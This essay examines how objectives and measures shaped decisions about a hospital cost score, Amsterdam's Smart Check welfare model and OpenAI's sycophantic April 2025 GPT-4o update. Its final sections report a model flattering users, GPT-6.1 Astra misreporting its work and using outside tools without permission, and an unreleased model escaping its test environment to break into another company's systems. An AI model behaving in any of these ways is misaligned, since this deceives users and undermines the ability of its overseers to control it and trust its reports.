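It is uncertain how firmly the government will enforce this. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had removed several compliance resources from the internet and reorganised itself. A federal court struck down parts of the regulation in October 2025, but HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the ruling affects only the provisions on gender identity. The department has said it will keep enforcing the protections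 against racial discrimination.

Rules on disclosure are getting weaker. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they supply with it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists some of them, including the tool's intended use, known risks, type of training data and any external validation. A hospital committee that read this disclosure, known as a "model card", carefully would have had a reasonable chance of noticing that a score for health needs had been trained on bills. The requirement never covered every risk score, since an insurer can run one on its claims data without using certified software.

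A rule that HHS finalised in October 2026 ends the requirement on 28 December. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the government's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance was expensive, and other rules already cover algorithm safety. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards were mainly useful to the people who choose and oversee a hospital's software.

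Hospitals can still use their contracts to ask for the information. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (Runquist, 2026) offers model clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it, with a separate approach for small hospitals and those that serve mainly poor patients. A large health system may have the staff and bargaining power to insist on such terms, but a small one may have to accept whatever the supplier is willing to disclose.

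## Amsterdam's test of a welfare-screening model

The hospitals that used the cost score learned of its racial gap from outside researchers. Amsterdam's welfare department looked for bias in its own model before it affected anyone, found some, corrected it and tested again. Officials had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch national government had used an algorithm that helped it wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021.

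Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, screened new applications for welfare benefits. Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. Smart Check would decide which applications to pass on instead of the caseworker. The city started designing it in 2019 and abandoned it in November 2023, after a pilot. The city gave the model's code to journalists and ran their tests on its own data, returning only totals because data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records.

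### Aims, inputs and training data

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which describes those tests, reports three aims from the city's internal documents. The first was to investigate fewer applicants while rejecting a higher share of those investigated. The other two were to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than the city's caseworkers. Rejecting a higher share is plainly a means to another end. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that people who receive more than they are entitled to must repay the excess, and the city hoped to keep them out of debt.

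The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each input contributed to a score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56 for human review rather than rejecting it. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check the flag, another would investigate and a third would make the decision.

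The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted depended on subjective judgement. If caseworkers had been too quick to find fault with foreigners, the model could learn to do the same. The past cases were also unusual in that more than half carried the label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people on benefits.

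### Who was worse off?

Smart Check could make two kinds of mistake: flagging an application that had nothing wrong with it, or missing one that did. The city cared most about the first kind. There are several ways to count wrong flags, however, and Lighthouse Reports published the results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
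| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Share of those with nothing to find that it flagged (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three rows show non-Dutch applicants doing worse, but the last row shows that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

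For every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, and 177 of those flags, a third, were wrong. If those 177 people were 43.88 percent of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to find, then about 403 had nothing to find and 597 deserved investigation. For every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, of whom 137 were flagged wrongly, and about 470 deserved investigation. The model flagged non-Dutch applicants much more often, but by the investigators' judgement more of them deserved investigation, so a smaller share of their flags were wrong.

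These rates of 60 and 47 percent are far above the caseworkers' usual 7 percent. The sample must have contained an unusual number of doubtful applications, so the figures don't apply to welfare applicants in general.

The reversal in the last row is also rather fragile, because it depends on the accuracy of the labels. If investigators had wrongly found fault with about 9 percent of the non-Dutch applicants counted as correctly flagged, and had made no such mistakes about Dutch applicants, the two groups would have the same false discovery rate.

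The city chose to equalise the second row, the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a groundless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear that burden equally. They rejected equalising the false discovery rate because they thought it was mostly about the model's efficiency. The argument for equalising it, according to Lighthouse Reports, is that a flag should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and that unequal rates could violate norms of equal treatment. Equalising the first row, known as statistical parity, suits people who think the city should not investigate one group more than another, whatever the investigations find.

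The false positive rate is the measure that matters most directly to an applicant who has done nothing wrong, and the city's choice would not have equalised it. Suppose the city had met its own standard by lowering the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch level of 13.70 percent. The model would still have wrongly flagged 137 of the 403 non-Dutch applicants with nothing to find. That is 34 percent of blameless non-Dutch applicants facing a possible investigation, against 26 percent of blameless Dutch applicants.

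### What the theorems prove

People were already arguing about these measures before Amsterdam built its model. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) studied defendants in Broward County, Florida, for ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23 percent of White ones. Northpointe, the company that sold the score, replied that a high rating indicated much the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. In ProPublica's data, 63 percent of Black defendants with such a rating reoffended, as did 59 percent of White ones. Both sides had their figures right, but ProPublica was comparing false positive rates, while Northpointe was in effect comparing false discovery rates.

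The dispute led several researchers to ask whether a score could satisfy both sides. For Amsterdam's four measures, the answer takes one line of arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, which here is the share of its applications that deserve investigation. The share with nothing to find is 1 − p, and so

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p)

If two groups have different base rates, they cannot match on both of these measures unless the model wrongly flags no one. The four measures in the table therefore cannot all be equal across the two groups.

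Three of these measures can be equal across groups at once, though. Suppose a model flags 40 out of every 100 people in each group, and 15 of those 40 flags are wrong. The groups then have the same share flagged, false positive share and false discovery rate. But if their base rates are 60 and 47 percent, the model wrongly flags 15 of 40 blameless people in one group and 15 of 53 in the other, so the false positive rates are 37.5 and 28 percent.

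Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, brings in the cases that a model misses. Write FPR for the false positive rate, FDR for the false discovery rate, and TPR for the share of deserving cases that the model catches. In any group where the model makes at least one correct flag,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

For the non-Dutch applicants, this is 1.48 × 0.5 × 0.59, which gives the 44 percent in the table. If two groups have different base rates but the same FDR, the first term differs between them and the second does not, so FPR or TPR must also differ. The only exception is a model with no wrong flags, for which FDR and FPR are both zero.

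Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores without a cut-off in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions. The score should be calibrated in each group, so that 60 percent of the people who score 0.6 turn out to be positive cases. The positive cases should have the same average score in both groups, and so should the negative cases. They showed that all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, and can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true.

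Lighthouse Reports calls it "mathematically guaranteed" that, if base rates differ, reducing bias on the false positive rate will increase bias on the false discovery rate, on statistical parity, or on both. This goes further than the theorems, which show only that certain gaps cannot all be zero. Narrowing one gap need not widen another, and counterexamples are easy to find.

In round numbers, the first model flagged 53 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, 18 of them wrongly, and 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly. If better information let the model avoid 8 of the wrong flags in the first group and 6 in the second, and nothing else changed, the gap in false positive rates would fall from 19 percentage points to 10, the gap in the share flagged from 18 to 16, and the gap in false discovery rates from 6.0 to 5.4.

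The claim is closer to the truth for a model that gets no more accurate. A correction that only moves flags from one group to the other, as Amsterdam's did, usually can't improve one measure without worsening another.

### A pass and then a failure

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Human experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By false positive share, the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

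The city checked its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the other direction, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, Lighthouse Reports found the model more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. This made the share of cases deserving investigation more similar across the two groups in the weighted data, so the model was less likely to learn to treat characteristics associated with a non-Western nationality as warning signs.

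The reweighting worked on the city's chosen measure. The false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The bias against men, which the developers had not tried to correct, remained. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as one would expect, since the first model's flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often. If the city had chosen the false discovery rate as its standard, it would have found a modest bias against Dutch people in the first model and concluded that the reweighting made it worse.

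The first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and reweighting widened the difference. The city did not notice because it did not include whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

The city then piloted the model on live applications, but sources give different dates for the pilot. The city had planned to start in March 2023. The Algorithm Register gives April to July, the city's research site openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The register's dates may only be the plan, because it describes the pilot as still under way. August seems the more likely end date, and the pilot could have started in April or June.

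The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had tended to wrongly flag the same groups. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased, although the model was meant to reduce them, and that they were hardly any more likely to find a problem than before.

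The city's research site gives a more favorable account. It says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is probably more reliable, since it used the city's own totals for the pilot and the city's page gives no figures. But neither comparison with caseworkers is very reliable. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications, but the Pulitzer Center's article, which Lighthouse Reports helped to produce, says that a person reviewed each application at the same time.

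In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. (*The Limits of Ethical AI*, a later summary by Lighthouse Reports, dates this to autumn 2024, but the other sources agree on 2023.) The city council endorsed the decision in April 2024. Some of the team had wanted another 12 months to improve the model.

### Whether to build it at all

The Participation Council was an official advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022, well before the pilot, the council advised the city to abandon the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights.

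The council's main argument was that the screening was disproportionate. It put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3 percent. To find them, the city would run every applicant's personal data through a risk model, including the data of the 97 percent or so who had done nothing fraudulent. The council thought this was too great an intrusion on people who have little choice about applying. Making the model more accurate would not reduce the number of people subjected to it.

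It also objected to the inputs. An early version used year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud. Its third complaint was that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. This complaint gained some support when elected city councillors learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin, after officials had worked on it for years.

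Advocates for benefit recipients also had practical worries. Henk Kroon, of the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that the model's mistakes would be harder to correct because officials could hide behind the system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said members wanted to know whether the model would help or hurt them. She and others thought the city should have been dealing with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in circumstances, and the distrust recipients felt from officials. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

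The city also had a serious case for the model, starting with the harm done by the existing system. More than half of investigations into applications found no wrongdoing. In such cases, said Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, the city may have "wrongly harassed people". A model that was better at choosing which applications to investigate would put fewer people through this. It could also catch mistakes before they turned into debts. The city projected that each year Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Development cost far less, an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, although one councillor wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff to contact people in person.

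Officials also argued that a model's bias is easier to find and correct than a person's. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter from the city's executive to the local audit office about algorithms in general, says that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than caseworkers, and that human bias is at least as hard to detect. The city first measured bias among its own caseworkers through Smart Check. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, described the approach as scientific, meaning that the city would find out whether the model worked and was not committed to continuing if it did not.

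The 3 percent figure does not settle the argument for either side. It covers only fraud, while the city also wanted to catch honest mistakes that would leave people in debt, which are presumably more common. A low fraud rate is also a reason to be unhappy with the caseworkers' many fruitless investigations. Van der Vliet would not have disputed that, since she said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. But her side did not have to defend the caseworkers to object to a new system that put every applicant's data through a risk score.

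The city acted on some of the advice by removing age as an input, reducing the number of inputs and taking more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. These changes improved Smart Check, but the council did not want it. The pilot's two main criteria were whether the model was unbiased and whether it detected problems better than caseworkers. The pilot did not test privacy or democratic control.

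### Objectives, conditions and the cut-off

For the Participation Council, an objective was missing, and the choice of objectives did predetermine the verdict. Anyone who treated the council's objection to profiling as a minimum requirement could have rejected Smart Check in 2022 without running a test. The council's one testable claim was that the model would add little of value, and the pilot confirmed it.

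The city's own objectives did not predetermine the verdict. The reweighted model passed in testing but failed in live use, which evidently surprised the officials who had expected it to succeed. Since the city used the same measures both times, the difference in results indicates that conditions had changed.

Lighthouse Reports thinks investigations increased because the cut-off was too low, since the model had learned from data in which more than half the cases deserved investigation. As a rough calculation, if 70 out of 1,000 ordinary applications deserved investigation and the model made mistakes at the rates it first showed for Dutch applicants, it would flag about 31 of the 70 and about 240 of the other 930. The city would have about 270 investigations to do instead of 70, and nearly nine out of ten would find nothing. The true figures would have been different, since ordinary applications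 are probably easier to clear than the doubtful ones in the training data. But the city knew both percentages before the pilot, so it could have done this calculation and raised the cut-off without changing its objectives.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and it is unclear whether a higher cut-off would have fixed it. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants in ways that the reweighting did not allow for. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, or 10 percent. A rate 22 percent higher for women would mean 98 wrong flags. With no real bias, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in six.

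The measure was flawed because it left out parents. The city had said it wanted no bias against vulnerable groups, but it checked only some of them. De Zwart had warned the city in a letter that the problem went deeper. Correcting bias against migrants as a whole would not guarantee fairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, and bias against such small groups would be hard to detect.

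His warning suggests that the city's final standard was almost impossible to meet. Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not be certain that it had prevented discrimination. But a city that checks enough groups will nearly always find a gap somewhere, and a pilot of 1,600 applications cannot prove there are none. If certainty was the requirement, officials could have predicted the verdict without a pilot. In October 2023 the audit office had advised the executive to discuss with the city council how much certainty about bias to aim for. The executive accepted the advice and promised proposals for the first half of 2024, but by then Smart Check was over.

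The alternative did not meet the standard of certainty either. Stopping Smart Check meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". His criticism is fair, but the pilot had not shown that the model was less biased than the caseworkers or better at finding problems, so it was reasonable for the city to stop experimenting with live applications.

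The city has since shown some interest in the caseworkers' side of the comparison. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to councillors that seems to date from mid-2024, describes a planned pilot in which officials would check some people at random as well as those who had aroused suspicion. The random checks would let the city estimate how often each group's cases contain errors when no caseworker has chosen whom to investigate, an estimate that Smart Check's training data lacked. They would also subject people to investigation solely to collect data. The Participation Council could not give its opinion because the city had abolished it at the start of 2024.

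## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, ran a small trial of an update to the chatbot. Unlike the pilot that led Amsterdam to abandon its welfare model, the trial went well. OpenAI released the update but had to withdraw it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of being honest or useful. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

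Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. It is unusually frank, but it gives no scores, weights or sample sizes, so readers can follow OpenAI's reasoning without being able to check it.

### Which checks could stop a launch

The update was to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, developers often test many small changes separately, combine them into one model, and evaluate that model before launch. OpenAI describes four kinds of check:

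| Check | What it covered | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on prepared test sets | Not described as blocking |
| Expert spot checks | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's values in conversation | Not described as blocking, though testers could raise doubts |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes |
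| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Not described as blocking |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. OpenAI ran these tests last, once it already believed an update was good. It also tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. OpenAI also put its most advanced models through further tests for catastrophic misuse.

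The blocking tests were therefore mostly about people with bad intentions, such as someone who asks for help with a weapon. That focus leaves out a well-meaning user who asks whether their business plan is brilliant and is told that it is.

### How approval became a reward

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals rate them, and the training process makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Developers choose how much each signal counts, so they face much the same problem as the city weighting its criteria for a tenants' helpline. Here, though, the weights affect how the system behaves as well as how people judge it.

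The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user asks whether to spend their savings on a food truck. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not released its own.) If approval has weight w, the total rewards are

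candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The two replies score equally when w, the weight on approval, is one third. At 0.2 the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66, and at 0.4 the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. If w started at zero, two changes that each added 0.2 would look harmless when developers tested them separately, but together they would reverse the result.

OpenAI's early assessment was that something like this had happened. The update also changed how ChatGPT used fresher data and memory, the feature that lets it draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

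Thumbs data may be especially unreliable. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up, since people click thumbs-down out of frustration but have less obvious reasons to reward a good answer. He also quotes John Schulman, a prominent researcher in this kind of training, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. The user with the food truck plan, for example, is not a neutral judge of replies about it.

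The thumbs data may not be the whole explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces where sycophancy emerges in the training of several open models and disputes the usual focus on preference data. Even if sycophancy starts earlier in training, developers still need later rewards that restrain it, and OpenAI believes its previous mix of rewards did that better.

### Good results and uneasy testers

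The offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good. In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made this research part of its launch process.

The good A/B result should not have been very surprising, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings to judge whether it had improved. The A/B tests also recorded side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but a flattering chatbot could easily do well on those too.

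Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the misgivings of a few testers against the update's good scores. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to follow automated evaluations and A/B tests instead of the testers. Lambert is more sympathetic, because he estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release and thinks researchers naturally trust measurements over a gut feeling. With so many measures, researchers can easily assume that they cover everything.

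It would be unreasonable to cancel every update that a tester finds slightly odd, but in this case the user data couldn't show whether the testers' doubts were justified. Suppose that, given those doubts, the update was equally likely to be a real improvement or merely more agreeable. If 80 percent of updates of each kind do well in A/B tests, a good result leaves the odds at one to one. OpenAI treated the users' approval as evidence against the testers, although a sycophantic model would have earned the same approval.

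### Four days in April

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It did not announce the change in advance, because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults.

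OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Even a few days of bad advice could therefore reach many people.

User feedback helped reveal the problem, but this does not establish that thumbs ratings were a good measure. OpenAI does not say that the ratings fell, and Lambert describes a huge public backlash. Someone who posts a ridiculous reply for others to see has stepped back from the conversation and judged it, whereas a thumbs-up may only mean that the user enjoyed the reply.

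### Approval and welfare

One good reason to want users to like ChatGPT is that people use an assistant they like, and so get more help from it. This makes pleasing users a means to the goal in OpenAI's first statement, which was to help people explore ideas, make decisions and envision possibilities. A thumbs-up is also evidence of that help, since people often approve of a reply because it helped them. By the time of the launch decision, OpenAI was treating this evidence as almost the same thing as helping.

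A company could also want its model to please users because it benefits when they keep coming back. According to Lambert, a surprising number of respected people in AI think OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose and reversed course only because of the reaction. He disagrees, saying that the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies have more immediate problems and aren't thinking about user retention. His evidence is private conversation, which outsiders can't check. But the mistake can be explained without that motive, since a team that sincerely wanted to help people could have made it with the same data.

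How well users' approval of an answer reflects its benefit to them depends a good deal on the subject. A programmer can run the code they asked for and find out within a minute whether it works. Someone who asks whether to resign on the spot may be delighted to hear "yes" and click thumbs-up before they know how good the advice was, then regret resigning three months later.

OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. As that kind of use grew, the same ratings would have become a worse guide to users' welfare, even with no change to the test.

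Averages can hide failures in a small share of conversations. Lambert asks what would follow if the new model was a far better assistant in most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. Suppose it was slightly better in 95 of every 100 conversations and gave harmful advice in the other five, all of them personal. An A/B test that counts every conversation equally would probably favour it. Looking at those five separately would not have helped much if OpenAI had still judged them by user approval, because those users may have been the most pleased.

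### A published rule with no launch test

Before the update, OpenAI had explicitly discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Outsiders therefore had some reason to believe that the flattery was a mistake and not a policy. This is one benefit of publishing such a document, which Lambert thinks every leading AI company should do.

But the rule had little effect on the launch. Of the four kinds of check, only the spot checks compared the model's general behaviour with the Model Spec, and they relied on what OpenAI called judgement and taste. They produced a faint warning that could not formally block the launch. In terms of the weighted sum, OpenAI valued honesty with users but gave it a weight close to zero in this decision.

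This makes the case harder to classify than the hospital risk score. The A/B tests already involved real users, so repeating the same measures in real use would probably have changed little. OpenAI had stated compliance with the Model Spec as an objective, and a perfect measure of it would have exposed the problem, so the fault was a poor proxy. But the fault was close to a missing objective, because nobody had turned the stated rule into a launch test.

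The choice of measures also came close to predetermining the verdict, because a model trained on user approval was likely to score well on it. A sycophancy test that could block a launch would probably have led to the opposite decision, and it would have been easy to defend because OpenAI's own rules called for it. But the company did not know beforehand how sycophantic the combined update would be, and it seems to have been surprised even though it had discussed the risk for some time.

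OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results were good and it had only rough measures or testers' opinions to go on. It promised to give spot checks more weight, improve its tests, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

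The promise about blocking launches matters most, because another sycophancy score would not have changed the April decision if managers could still overrule it by citing users who liked the update. OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, or how strongly, so its managers kept a lot of discretion.

### Measuring sycophancy

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) defines sycophancy more broadly than flattery, as optimising for the user's approval at the expense of truth, safety or appropriate role boundaries. Its examples include repeating a user's false beliefs, giving too much emotional validation, and presenting uncertain claims as facts. The researchers use a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a chatbot is to become more sycophantic if its training gives too much weight to a particular value. The model also judges whether a chatbot could satisfy that value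 without being sycophantic. OpenAI could usefully have asked both questions about thumbs-up ratings, since a chatbot can earn a thumbs-up with a candid reply but often more easily with a flattering one.

OpenAI released its next main model, GPT-5, in August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, quotes sycophancy results from the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model. In an offline test, the developers gave each model a fixed set of messages that could provoke a sycophantic reply. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, which is 64 percent lower (lower is better). In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy was 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying ones.

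These are large improvements, and the two methods broadly agree. The baseline was the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI withdrew in April, so the gains probably do not come only from undoing a bad update.

*GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that the improvement is real but warns that if developers penalise the flattery they can detect, a model may learn to flatter people in ways they don't notice, which would be more dangerous. A falling score could then mean either less sycophancy or better-hidden sycophancy. Using real conversations doesn't fully solve this, because somebody still has to recognise the sycophantic replies.

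OpenAI also began to measure harms that are closer to users' welfare. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. It reports a 65 to 80 percent reduction in responses that fell short of the desired behaviour, and introduces a set of tests for emotional reliance. Language models grade the responses in the report's safety tests. Involving experts improves on thumbs ratings, since experts can judge a reply without having been flattered by it, but the results still don't show what happened to the people who read the replies.

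Training sycophancy out of a model does not always work. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied one method to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. The model's sycophancy rate rose from 16 to 19 percent in one comparison and fell from 20 to 19 percent in another, but both changes could easily be due to chance. The first comparison seems to have used about 100 questions, so the rate would have had to fall by roughly half for the researchers to be confident of an improvement. Small tests can miss a useful gain as easily as a worsening that affects a few conversations in every hundred.

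### Users who wanted the old model back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menus. Many users asked for GPT-4o back. According to Surge AI, a company that organises human evaluations of AI models, they had found GPT-4o more personable, human and engaging, while GPT-5 seemed stiff and robotic.

By OpenAI's measures GPT-5 was much less sycophantic, but some of the people it was meant to benefit liked it less. This is a problem for the view that less sycophancy is simply better for users. These people were adults who had used both models, and it would be condescending to assume that they were all mistaken about their own good. A person who mainly wants company and a person who wants a second opinion on a contract could reasonably give approval different weights, one above and the other below the one-third in the food truck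 example.

Still, the backlash is weak evidence that OpenAI was wrong to withdraw the April update. The users who complained in August were not asking for that version, which had been available for only a few days. Warmth is also different from sycophancy, since a reply can be kind and still say that the food truck will probably lose money. And the people who protest online may not be typical of hundreds of millions of users.

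Their protest also can't show whether GPT-4o was good for them, because it is only more evidence that they liked it. It would be more informative to ask people several weeks later whether they are glad they followed the chatbot's advice, though some will want to defend a choice they have already made.

OpenAI responded partly by offering more choice. Its first statement on the April episode had conceded that one default personality could not suit everyone, and Çıtak (2025), in *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy*, reports that GPT-5 arrived with four optional personalities. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement about tone, but it does not settle whether a user should be able to choose a chatbot that agrees with false beliefs when the results may affect other people.

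### Alignment tests that stopped a release

By September 2026, OpenAI was using some tests of behaviour to block models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new evaluation of alignment, or how well a model does what people intend, that a model must pass before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. The report also says that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on tests of emotional reliance among users under 18. These tests use deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary conversations.

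Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Zeff's Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), says the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

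GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so an evaluation of capability alone would have supported its release. In April 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. Seventeen months later a poor result on deception helped stop the launch, as the company had promised such results would. But the choice of objectives did not predetermine this verdict. GPT-6 Astra had improved at staying within its authorised scope, and OpenAI learned only by testing GPT-6.1 Astra that the new version was worse at this.

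The promises of May 2025 were probably not the only reason for the change. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out how the company now controls models from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary, explains that OpenAI tightened its requirements after the break-in. A model must now pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI will halt training or withhold a release if the evidence is not good enough.

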